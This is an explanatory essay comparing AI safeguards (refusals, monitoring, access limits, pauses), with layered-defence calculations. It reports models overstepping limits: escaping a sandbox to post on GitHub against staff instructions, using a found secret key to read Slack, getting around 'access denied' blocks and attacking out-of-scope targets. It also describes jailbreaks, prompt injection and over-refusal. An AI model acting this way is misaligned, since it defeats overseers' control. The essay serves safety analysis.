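# Refusal training, monitoring, access restriction and pausing: how AI developers and governments choose among safety measures

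## What are the measures, and what would it mean for one to replace another?

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The strongest of these models can find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them, and developers worry that they could also help with biological and chemical weapons. A safeguard is any measure meant to make harm from a model less likely or less severe. Four kinds recur in the companies' own accounts: refusal training, which makes the model decline harmful requests; monitoring, which checks what people ask and what the model does so that a person or an automated system can respond; access restriction, which limits who can use a model or which of its capabilities they can use; and pausing, which temporarily stops training, internal use or release. Whether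 a developer can use more of one and less of another depends partly on which harms each can prevent or limit.

### Two routes to harm

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards around the company's model Astra, separates two routes to severe harm. One is misuse, in which a person uses the model for a harmful purpose, such as breaking into a hospital's network. The other is unauthorised model action, in which the model does something harmful or forbidden that no user asked for.

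AI models took unauthorised action several times in 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the cases, including a July intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face that OpenAI traced to its own AI. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. The models were being tested on their hacking skills, not acting on a criminal's request, and in Anthropic's cases someone had left internet access open by mistake.

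OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a milder case that shows the mechanism better. Staff told a model to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat tool. The model instead followed the instructions for entrants to the public benchmark it was working on, which were to post on GitHub, a public site for code. Its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) blocked this, so the model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one, and posted. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked.

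Most misuse can happen only after release because it requires a user, but a running model with some tools can take unauthorised actions even during training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the risk of misuse depends on the safeguards a developer installs and how it tests them, whereas the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well people can look inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

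### Where each measure acts

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of data, which gives it broad abilities but no habit of refusing requests. Further training ("post-training") shapes how it behaves. The developer then tests the model, lets its own staff use it, releases it to a small group, and finally releases it to everyone. In practice, these stages overlap a good deal.

Refusal training is part of post-training, and *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes how it is usually done. Developers show the model examples of good answers, including refusals to explain bomb-making. People or other AI systems then compare the model's answers, and developers use reinforcement learning to push it towards the preferred ones. Developers also write attacks themselves and train the model to resist them. These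 methods change the model's behaviour without removing the underlying knowledge, which is why a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent) can work by rephrasing a request or splitting it into steps. Refusal training affects every user, and an over-cautious model can turn away someone with an ordinary medical question. The developer can reverse refusal training by training the model further. It can also be easy to undo for anyone who has a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. *Frontier Mitigations* reports that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough, and Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, a survey from the time of GPT-4, cites a study that undid the training of Meta's Llama models for under $200.

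Training a model to refuse harmful requests differs from training it to stay within its instructions when the request is harmless. OpenAI did both with Astra and measured them separately. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, with bait placed in the surrounding security systems, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the bait 56% of the time and Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own tests, and a developer's own tests can miss problems. Anthropic conceded that its pre-release auditing had not found misalignment as severe as its own incidents revealed.

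Monitoring covers whatever activity someone chooses to watch. Much of it relies on classifiers, automated detectors that flag or block particular content or behaviour. Some read text, while others, called probes, read the model's internal activity and need less computation. When a detector fires, the system can block an answer, end a session or alert a human reviewer, and the developer can ban the account. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how this works inside the company. Detectors run at every token (roughly, every word fragment) the model produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. If a critical security boundary seems to have failed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless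 they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Monitoring does not change the model. It interrupts only the people and tasks it flags, though everyone whose conversations the developer logs gives up some privacy. The developer can quickly make a detector stricter or laxer without retraining the model. A ChatGPT user whose task the monitor has stopped may be able to review the action and continue. Monitoring's persistent weakness is that a user can split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces, perhaps spread over several accounts.

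Access restriction limits who can use a model or some of its capabilities. A developer can verify identities, offer different capabilities to different tiers of user, or begin with a few partners and then add more. A trusted access programme gives vetted users capabilities withheld from the public. OpenAI, for example, planned to open Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, then to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar split between Claude Fable 5, which customers use with safeguards on, and Claude Mythos 5, which selected partners use without the cyber safeguards. Access restriction burdens the people it excludes. A developer can grant or remove access quickly while the model runs on its own computers, but it can no longer control who uses the model once it publishes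 the weights for download.

(The Frontier Model Forum also files sandboxing under access control. A sandbox limits what the model can reach rather than who can reach the model, so it bears mainly on unauthorised action.)

### Four things called a pause

"Pausing" covers several decisions that have little in common except delay.

Pausing training stops a model from developing further. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It stopped again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October. A pause can also be partial. Anthropic suspended only its higher-risk training environments for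 several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes. A pause can also come before training begins. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic moved early training of its next model from November to January, although no incident had prompted the decision. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that smaller-scale research would continue.

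Pausing internal use means that the developer's own staff and systems stop using a model, whether or not it is finished. OpenAI did this with the model that escaped its sandbox to post on GitHub. The company wrote new tests based on the failures, added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, replayed some of the old situations, and then restored limited access. Anthropic's 14-day wait is narrower, since it only delays using a new model to help with research on future models.

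Delaying release keeps a model from the public while the company may go on training and using it. Beaumont (2026) reported one such delay, of GPT-6.1 Astra, in *OpenAI delays release of latest artificial intelligence model over security concerns*. The practice predates the incidents of 2026. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back its first Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety properties. An earlier pause can also delay a release. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra was some weeks late because everything had stopped after the Hugging Face incident and the company had then taken extra time over safety.

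Withdrawing a released model takes it from people who already depend on it. Withdrawal works if the model runs on the developer's servers, but not if it is an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) points out that others can use and modify open-weight models beyond the original developer's control.

A developer can lift any of these pauses in a day, but it can't recover the lost time. Each pause is temporary and applies to only one firm. Stopping AI development as a whole is a separate proposal, which Amodei called "both infeasible and undesirable" in the essay that announced Anthropic's delay.

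The table sets the measures against the two routes, with unauthorised action divided by where it happens.

| Measure | Misuse | Unauthorised action inside the developer | Unauthorised action after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes, until a jailbreak works | Little | Little |
| Monitoring | Yes, if it covers customers | Yes, if it covers training, tests and staff use | Yes, if it checks the model's actions |
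| Vetting customers | Yes | None | Little: fewer people run the model |
| Pausing training | Only by postponing the model | Yes, for the runs it stops | Only by postponing the model |
| Pausing internal use | None | Yes, for the uses it stops | None |
| Delaying release | Yes, while it lasts | None | Yes, while it lasts |
| Withdrawing a model | Yes, unless copies are out | None | Yes, unless copies are out |

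Refusals do little in the middle column because nobody has made a harmful request for the model to refuse, and vetting customers does nothing because no customer is involved. Some of the riskiest testing also happens with protections deliberately off or reduced. Anthropic, for example, gives cyber evaluators models with reduced safeguards because they could not otherwise measure what the model can do. OpenAI believes, from retrospective tests, that the safeguards it ran for customers at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion. If that is right, the company already had adequate protection but was not using it where the model was running.

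Monitoring is the only row with a "yes" in every column, and each "yes" is conditional. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI did not monitor all the training and other internal work in which models used tools. Anthropic's monitoring had a gap in evaluations, especially those run by outside firms.

### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Rather than choosing measures afresh for every model, many developers follow a safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with one by November 2025. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum describes two stages. First, the developer tests whether a model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the developer applies safeguards and judges whether the residual risk, the risk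 that remains with all of them in place, is low enough to proceed.

Astra shows how a capability threshold can affect safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the level at which a model can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That possibility was enough for OpenAI to extend monitoring from Astra's training and tests to every internal use of the model with tools. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Frameworks differ in how closely they prescribe the mix of safeguards, and where they leave room, the developer has to decide whether more of one measure can make up for less of another.

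### Substitutes and complements

Two measures are substitutes if strengthening one reduces the safety that the other adds, and complements if strengthening one increases it. Heating and jumpers are substitutes because a jumper adds little comfort in a warm house. A burglar alarm and a guard are complements because an alarm is more useful when someone responds to it, and a guard is more useful when an alarm shows him where to go.

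A developer may use refusals, monitoring and access limits together even if they are substitutes. On a cold night, most people put on a jumper and also turn up the heating, because the last few degrees of heat are expensive and a third jumper makes it hard to move. Similarly, when a safety measure has serious drawbacks at full strength, it makes sense to use less of it and add another. Using the measures together therefore does not show that they are complements. Substitutes can also increase together when the need for them grows, as when the night gets colder and the household adds a jumper and turns up the heating. Something like this happened with Astra. OpenAI strengthened refusals, monitoring and access limits all at once because the model had become more dangerous, so we can infer very little from this about how the measures affect one another.

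The industry's vocabulary obscures how one safeguard can replace another. The Frontier Model Forum calls safeguards "complementary layers of protection", but then says that models with stronger behavioural alignment "might need fewer access restrictions", which describes substitutes. By "complementary" the Forum seems to mean only that one layer can catch what another misses. This is the usual justification for using several safeguards, known as defence in depth, and it fits substitutes quite well, because a backup is most useful when the first layer fails often and useless if it never fails. OpenAI hopes to align future models so well that its misalignment monitors have nothing left to catch. But it also insists that monitoring cannot replace good alignment, so it evidently doesn't think the substitution works equally well in reverse.

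A third possibility is that two measures deal with separate harms, as many in the table do, so neither changes the value of the other. A developer that vets its customers and also monitors its training runs may need both because customers and training runs are different sources of danger. To find out which relation holds, one would have to keep the model and the threat fixed, strengthen one safeguard, and see how much the other still adds. The next section gives formulas for that comparison.

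### Two meanings of "stronger"

So far, "stronger" has meant either that a measure removes more risk or that it forbids more use. The two often increase together. If a developer sets a detector to respond to fainter signs of trouble, it will catch more attacks but also produce more false positives, which are legitimate requests or actions that the safeguard wrongly blocks. But one can increase without the other, since a better detector catches more attacks with no more false positives, and a poor one can block a lot of legitimate work while attackers evade it.

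OpenAI describes using both kinds of strengthening for Astra. It trained the model to resist more jailbreaks, which is an attempt to remove more risk. It also made the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk, which forbids more use. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards at launch to cause more friction than it ultimately wants, including for people doing defensive security work.

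Stronger refusals could lead a developer to loosen its access rules or to make them more elaborate, depending on how the refusals are stronger. If they stop more attackers, the developer has less need to restrict who may use the model. If they only block a wider range of requests, security researchers and other legitimate users find the public model useless for their work, and the developer has more reason to set up a trusted access programme for them. A pause is as strong as possible in both ways, because while it lasts it removes all the new risk and all the use that would have come from the activity it stops.

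## When does one safeguard make another less valuable, and when more?

Whether one safeguard makes another less or more valuable depends mostly on whether an attacker has to beat both or only one. If a request for help with a cyberattack has to get past the model's refusals and then a classifier, better refusals leave the classifier with less to catch. But when a monitor raises alarms and staff act on them, the attack succeeds if either fails, so a better monitor makes the staff more useful. The formulas below make this exact, all using one invented example in which people make 10,000 attempts to get harmful help from a model.

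### Filters in a row

Suppose there are H harmful attempts. The first safeguard stops a fraction a of them, so H(1−a) reach the second. If the second stops a fraction b of those, H(1−a)(1−b) get through, and the two safeguards together stop H(a+b−ab). For example, if there are 10,000 attempts and each safeguard stops 90% of those that reach it, 1,000 pass the first and 100 pass both.

The −ab term in that formula makes the layers substitutes. Improving the second layer by one percentage point stops 50 more attempts if the first layer stops half of them, but only 10 more if the first layer stops 90%, because fewer attempts reach the second layer. However good the first layer is, the second still reduces the attempts that reach it by a factor of ten. In calculus terms, the cross effect (the change in one layer's marginal value as the other gets stronger) is −H.

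This assumes that the layers are independent, meaning that the second layer stops the same share of the attempts that get past the first as it does of all attempts. Often it stops a smaller share, because attempts that get past one filter tend to be cleverer. Suppose the second layer stops 90% of all attempts but only half of those that get past the first. Then 500 of the 1,000 get through, five times as many as before. The layers are now closer substitutes, because the second stops only 500 attempts that the first missed, rather than 900. If both layers missed exactly the same attempts, the second would add nothing.

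Vetting customers can act as a third filter. If it cuts the attempts from 10,000 to 2,000, then 200 pass the first layer and 100 pass both, which makes up for the layers' shared weakness. But this works only if the people behind the remaining attempts are no more skilled than those turned away. An identity check probably deters a bored teenager more than a criminal group with forged papers. In the worst case, the other layers would have stopped all 8,000 excluded attempts anyway, so 500 still get through.

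### Alarms and responses

Let d be the share of attempts that a monitor detects, and r the share of detected attempts that someone stops in time. The developer stops H·d·r attempts. If both shares are 90%, it stops 8,100 of the 10,000 attempts and 1,900 get through, compared with 100 for two independent filters that each stop 90%.

Improving the response by one percentage point stops 50 more attempts if the monitor detects half of them, and 90 more if it detects 90%. The cross effect is +H, so detection and response are complements. Monitoring and the power to cut off a user's access are related in this way, because either is worthless without the other. A ban also achieves little if the banned user can open another account. The Frontier Model Forum suggests identity checks that make it difficult for people with special access to open duplicate accounts, which should also make monitoring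 them more valuable.

An AI judge's effectiveness can depend on whether a human reviews the actions it flags. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested judges that check each action an AI agent proposes before the agent carries it out. (An agent is an AI system that can use tools, for example to delete files or send messages.) Of the 560 actions that should have been blocked, one judge let through 1.4%, either approving them or only issuing a warning, and passed another 47 (8.4%) to a human reviewer. If there is no reviewer and those 47 actions go ahead, the judge's miss rate rises to 9.8%.

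A monitor and its responders together form one layer, which stops a share d·r of the attempts that reach it. This layer is a substitute for refusals because H(1−a)(1−dr) attempts get past both, so the more one stops, the fewer are left for the other to stop. Monitoring can therefore complement response while substituting for refusals.

### The weakest link

A person who wants to misuse a model might try to beat the safeguards on the developer's service, or might avoid the service by getting a stolen copy of the weights. In the simplest case, every attacker takes the easier route, so the overall protection is only as strong as the weaker safeguard. If the service would stop 99% of 10,000 attempts and the security around the weights would stop 95%, then 500 succeed, and raising the service's figure to 99.9% changes nothing. If the security around the weights would stop 99.9%, the same improvement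 to the service would cut the number of successful attempts from 100 to 10.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that everyone who can beat the stronger protection can also beat the weaker one. If the two abilities are independent, the same formula applies as for the alarm and response: the developer stops 99% × 95% of the attempts, and about 600 get through. A single thief could also publish the weights, leaving the developer with no more control than if it had released them itself.

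Monitoring and account bans do not work on a stolen copy of a model, and the safeguards inside the model work poorly. For example, unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, but *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that people can reverse it by training the model on fewer than 100 examples. Leaving harmful material out of the original training data seems to hold up better.

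### Defence in depth and common-cause failure

The usual picture of defence in depth is a stack of Swiss cheese slices. Every slice has holes, and harm gets through only where the holes line up. In Bengio and colleagues' version, the slices are safer training, filters around the finished product, monitoring after release and, last, society's ability to withstand harm that gets past the rest.

How much protection a set of safeguards provides depends on how often they all fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the two extremes for ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If the techniques always fail together, they fail 10% of the time, and nine of the ten add no protection. A failure in which one weakness defeats several safeguards at once is called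 a common-cause failure. The shared weakness in the invented example, which raised the number of successes from 100 to 500, is a mild case.

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making a model's own behaviour safe against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a model learning early in training to feign good behaviour. They found that three relatively cheap techniques share almost all their weaknesses: training on people's ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker AI supervise a stronger one. All three depend on much the same training process and on answers being easier to judge than to produce. The techniques that shared the fewest weaknesses with these three were also the most expensive or the least compatible with how companies now build models.

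Dung and Mai's analysis is based on reasoning, and they call it exploratory, so it doesn't show how often the techniques would fail together in practice. It also leaves out monitoring and access limits, though they think such measures are promising additions because they work so differently. If they are right, a developer may gain more from a mediocre safeguard of a new kind than from a good one of a familiar kind. In the invented example, a second layer that independently stops 60% of attempts lets 400 through, compared with 500 for the 90% layer with the shared weakness.

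### Testing safeguards alone and together

The share of attempts that get past two filters depends on each filter's miss rate and the correlation between their misses. If the miss rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation is ρ, that share is p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)) (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*). For two filters that each miss 10%, it is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so a correlation of about 0.44 gives the 5% in the invented example.

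Yang found a real pair of filters very close to that. Two AI judges, both versions of Claude, each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of those actions, but both missed 5.2%. Using a judge from another company helped little. When Yang instead paired a judge with a list of 174 fixed rules that look for suspicious patterns in the text of an action, the pair missed 1.3%, about the rate expected if their errors were independent.

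Yang expresses such results as a number of layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the layers' average (geometric mean) miss rate. Two independent layers score 2. The invented pair that lets 500 attempts through scores 1.3. Yang's pairs of judges scored between 1.2 and 1.4 on the stricter count, which treats a referral to a human as a miss. The rules paired with one judge scored between 1.9 and 2.1.

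A safeguard's own accuracy did not reliably predict how much it added to other safeguards. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule list's misses by a fifth but added nothing to a stack of three judges, because the judges already caught those actions. These results don't show that rules and judges are independent in general, since Yang's formal test of independence was inconclusive and nobody was trying to evade the safeguards. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a collection they covered poorly.

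Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two small, older open models, first separately and then as a stack, using attacks that adapted to the defences. Wherever the comparison was precise enough to tell, more attacks got past the stack than the separate tests had predicted. The stack also wrongly refused 83% of harmless requests, against a prediction of 60%. False positives accumulate because any one layer can block a request. Separate tests can also mislead because some safeguards alter what the next one receives.

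The results of these experiments seem to conflict on whether different kinds of safeguard fail separately. Alotaibi and Ahmed found no pair of safeguards whose failures were more strongly correlated than the results of two runs of the same attack on a model with no safeguards. That baseline correlation was high, at 0.62, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. This difference in difficulty explained 71% of the correlation between the safeguards other than the strongest. A new kind of safeguard may therefore share more failures with existing ones than its design suggests. But the only safeguard in their stack that used no AI model never blocked anything, so their experiment could not show whether simple rules fail separately from AI judges, as they seemed to in Yang's data.

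The shares a and b also depend on the kind of attack. One safeguard, a separate model that screened requests and answers, cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 74% to 3%, while most of the other safeguards made no measurable difference. A second kind of attack took a thirtieth of the effort and got past the same safeguard 19% of the time. A developer that multiplies together the results of separate tests can easily overestimate its protection. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards both separately and together, because separate tests show which safeguard is weak and combined tests can expose problems among safeguards that work properly alone.

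### The cheapest combination

A developer that has already decided how much residual risk to accept can look for the cheapest combination of safeguards that meets that target. Suppose it will accept at most 100 successes from the 10,000 attempts. At prices that are also invented, a layer that stops 90% of attempts costs $1 million, one that stops 99% costs $5 million, and vetting that cuts attempts to 2,000 costs $1.5 million.

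| Combination | Attempts that get through | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One 99% layer | 100 | $5 million |
| Two independent 90% layers | 100 | $2 million |
| Two 90% layers with a shared weakness | 500 | $2 million |
| The same two layers, plus vetting | 100 | $3.5 million |

The two independent layers are substitutes, yet buying both is cheaper than raising one from 90% to 99%. Either option cuts the remaining successes tenfold, but improving the first layer costs another $4 million, while adding a second costs $1 million. A mixture is usually cheapest when each further tenfold cut within a layer costs more than the last. If the 99% layer cost only $1.8 million, the developer should buy it alone. When the developer can adjust both layers gradually, the cheapest mixture is the one in which an extra dollar spent on either layer cuts successes by the same proportion.

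The table also shows that the developer has to spend $1.5 million on vetting to make up for the shared weakness. It should therefore be willing to pay up to that much extra for a second layer that fails independently of the first.

When safeguards are complements, there is less room to trade one off against another. To stop 9,000 of the 10,000 attempts through monitoring alone, d·r must be at least 0.9, so neither detection nor response can fall below 90%, however good the other is. When protection is only as strong as the weaker safeguard, it makes no sense to pay to make one stronger than the other.

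### Can an added safeguard make a model less safe?

In the cases so far, an extra safeguard at worst added nothing, but Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that for agents its marginal safety "can be *negative*". They accept that refusal training suits cases where the harm lies in the text itself, such as instructions for a weapon. But a command to delete a customer's account can be routine or disastrous, depending on whether the user had authority to order it. They argue that the text a model reads doesn't show whether the user has this authority, so safety training can teach the model only what attacks usually look like.

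The main evidence comes from *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), an experiment by the same two researchers. They compared small open models with versions that developers had trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. One request told the agent to delete a particular user's account, supposedly to demonstrate account deletion for a quality test. The original Llama 3 model refused. A version with the extra training deleted the account, and it fell for 78% of similarly disguised requests, against 22% for the original. Across all attacks, the original refused 82.7%, while two defended versions refused 37.4% and 26.7%. The extra training also made the models worse at harmless work. One declined to search a folder for a quarterly report, although it had the tools to do so.

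Much of the large fall in refusals may come from how the researchers chose the attacks. They picked 160 of the 289 because an original model had refused them and a defended one had complied. Those attacks make up 55% of the set, which is close to the falls in refusals of 45 and 56 percentage points. The researchers did not include a matching group of attacks that had fooled the original model and failed against a defended one. The results therefore show that the training made models comply with some attacks they would otherwise have refused, but not whether it did more harm than good overall.

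The defence did much less badly in a comparison on 500 attacks without that selection. Meta's defended version of Llama 3.1 refused 68.0% of them, against 79.6% for the original. When the researchers labelled the untrusted text as Meta intended, the defended version also refused 79.6%, though it wrongly refused 3.6% of harmless requests, up from 0.6%. Used this way, the safeguard brought no measured benefit, but it hardly made the model less secure. The models tested were also tiny compared with those of frontier developers. On OpenAI's own bait test, Astra did far better than its predecessor, which suggests the opposite effect.

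Li and Zhao propose moving the safeguard outside the model, to a mechanism that checks each action against the permissions the user actually gave. They see this as a reason to remove defences from the model itself. But OpenAI's model made a forbidden post on GitHub even though staff had told it where to post, so missing information can't explain that failure. The sandbox, a barrier outside the model, also failed in that case. A developer that can't fully trust either layer has good reason to keep both.

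Li and Zhao are still right that extra training can do damage in a way that a separate filter can't. A filter that can only block requests will never let through something the other layers would have stopped, unless the developer relaxes those layers because of it. Further training changes the same weights that produce the model's existing refusals. If it lowered those refusals from 90% to 80% in the invented example, the number of attempts that get past two independent layers would double from 100 to 200. A test of the newly trained behaviour alone could miss this, so the developer would have to rerun the old refusal tests on the new model.

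## How do refusal training and monitoring share the work?

Suppose a customer asks Astra to find a flaw in the code of a widely used file-sharing program and write a working attack that exploits it. The program's own engineers might want this to prove that the flaw is serious, but so might a gang planning to extort the program's users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes the checks that such a request goes through.

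### One request, several checks

The model first decides how to respond to a request. It can read the whole conversation and, unlike the later checks, write a different answer, for example one that explains a security flaw and how to fix it without supplying the attack. But one conversation may reveal very little about who is asking. Someone who has spent a week collecting pieces of an attack can open a new chat and look like any other user.

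In higher-risk cases, OpenAI uses probes to monitor Astra's internal activity while it writes an answer. If the activity suggests that Astra is about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. This can stop an answer before the user sees the dangerous part. OpenAI has to train the probes separately for each model because the patterns of activity differ between models.

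Every conversation also goes through a two-stage text check. A fast classifier picks out messages related to cybersecurity or to biological and chemical risks. A slower reasoning model then compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. This check is stricter than the model's own refusals on some dual-use work (work with both legitimate and harmful uses). For example, it restricts large automated searches for vulnerabilities by users outside the trusted access programme, even where Astra's training would let it help. The refusals apply to everybody, but OpenAI can relax the monitor's tighter limit for vetted users without retraining the model.

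A user who splits the work into small pieces may still get through, so OpenAI also reviews accounts. Repeated attempts to chain exploits together can lead to a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one, after which OpenAI may watch the account more closely, restrict it or ban it. When another company's app uses Astra, that company can attach an identifier to each user so OpenAI can act against one person rather than the whole app.

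Account review uses the most evidence but happens last, when the user may already have what they wanted. OpenAI worries less about a single biology answer getting through, because it expects an attacker to need tailored help at many steps. That argument seems weaker for cyberattacks, where one working exploit can be enough.

OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests. This may help, but Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment suggested that safeguards can also fail together because some requests are harder to judge than others.

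### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI's earlier models learned either to answer a request in full or to refuse it. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this can go wrong. They asked OpenAI's o3 model for the electrical specifications needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious, although both requests were for the same information. Refusal training had taught the model to judge the request rather than the danger of the answer.

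Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an alternative called "safe completion". During reinforcement learning, one grader scores an answer's safety from 0 to 1, another scores its helpfulness on the same scale, and the two scores are multiplied to give the reward. A clearly dangerous answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because it is unhelpful. A general explanation without the operational details can score well on both, as can a refusal that offers a safe alternative.

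The researchers trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model. One received refusal training and the other safe-completion training, with no other differences between them. The researchers ran both on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT and used an AI grader to judge the answers. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts. It was about as safe as the refusal version on benign and malicious prompts, except that it was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit activity.

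They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained with safe completion. GPT-5 Thinking was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. But it was also newer and more capable, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from safe completion.

Human reviewers then judged answers to 2,000 of the prompts, all about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policies. To judge helpfulness, they compared two answers side by side and could call a tie.

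| Model | Answers rated safe | Comparisons won on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matched experiment: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched experiment: safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

In the matched experiment, the AI grader's helpfulness score for safe answers to malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Much of that rise may come from refusals that include safety advice, because a bare refusal gets the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice gets a higher one. The drop in how harmful the unsafe answers were matters more for safety. Among unsafe answers to a set of biology prompts, the grader rated 42.7% of o3's as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

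Safe completion probably also changes what the monitors contribute. The model now evaluates answers, as an output classifier does, so the two may overlap more than they did when the model evaluated requests. A partial answer also gives the user some usable information. Yuan and colleagues graded each answer alone, so their results don't show whether a patient user could combine several harmless-looking answers into a harmful one. If so, review across conversations becomes more important.

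### What Astra's refusal score measures

Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber jailbreaks in a fixed set of prompts, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. AI attackers wrote the prompts to get past earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise one attacker's style. OpenAI tested the models without the classifiers that surround them in the product.

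GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results are unsurprising because the attackers were trying to beat earlier models. The biology results show how much the choice of prompts matters. On high-risk biology jailbreaks from the same kind of attacker, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and Astra 97.3%. On another set of severe biology prompts, drawn from synthetic data, red-teaming (deliberate attacks by testers) and real traffic, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.943 out of 1 for safety and Astra 0.998. Astra did better on both sets, but its improvement looks dramatic on the first and modest on the second.

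These are the company's own figures, and none measures real-world risk, which depends on how often people try such attacks, how many the other safeguards stop, and whether the answers that get through enable anyone to do harm. Outside evidence is limited. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though it also blocked more harmless requests. Four private testing firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits and added protections against them.

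A persistent user can also get past a refusal rate of 91.5%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and 8.5% isn't a real-world rate, but this is why it helps to look for repeated attempts from one account as well as judging each request.

### Why OpenAI added a monitor for the model's own conduct

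All these tests begin with a user who wants something harmful. OpenAI added a separate monitor to catch harmful acts by the model that no user asked for. It reads the user's messages and the model's reasoning, actions and answers for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions, for example by deleting files or transferring private data without permission. If it finds a serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation. The monitor uses considerable computing power. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that the monitor shows the company how its models behave in use, which helps it improve their alignment, and adds protection when alignment fails.

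OpenAI's alignment tests show why it might want that protection. In one test, the model met an obstacle such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with each model, and its monitor flagged 73 serious cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for Astra. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

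OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that the GPT-5.6 generation was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, so GPT-5.6 Sol is an undemanding standard. Astra's good results also did not hold in every test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave it difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra sometimes noticed that the setting was simulated, which makes the result harder to interpret.

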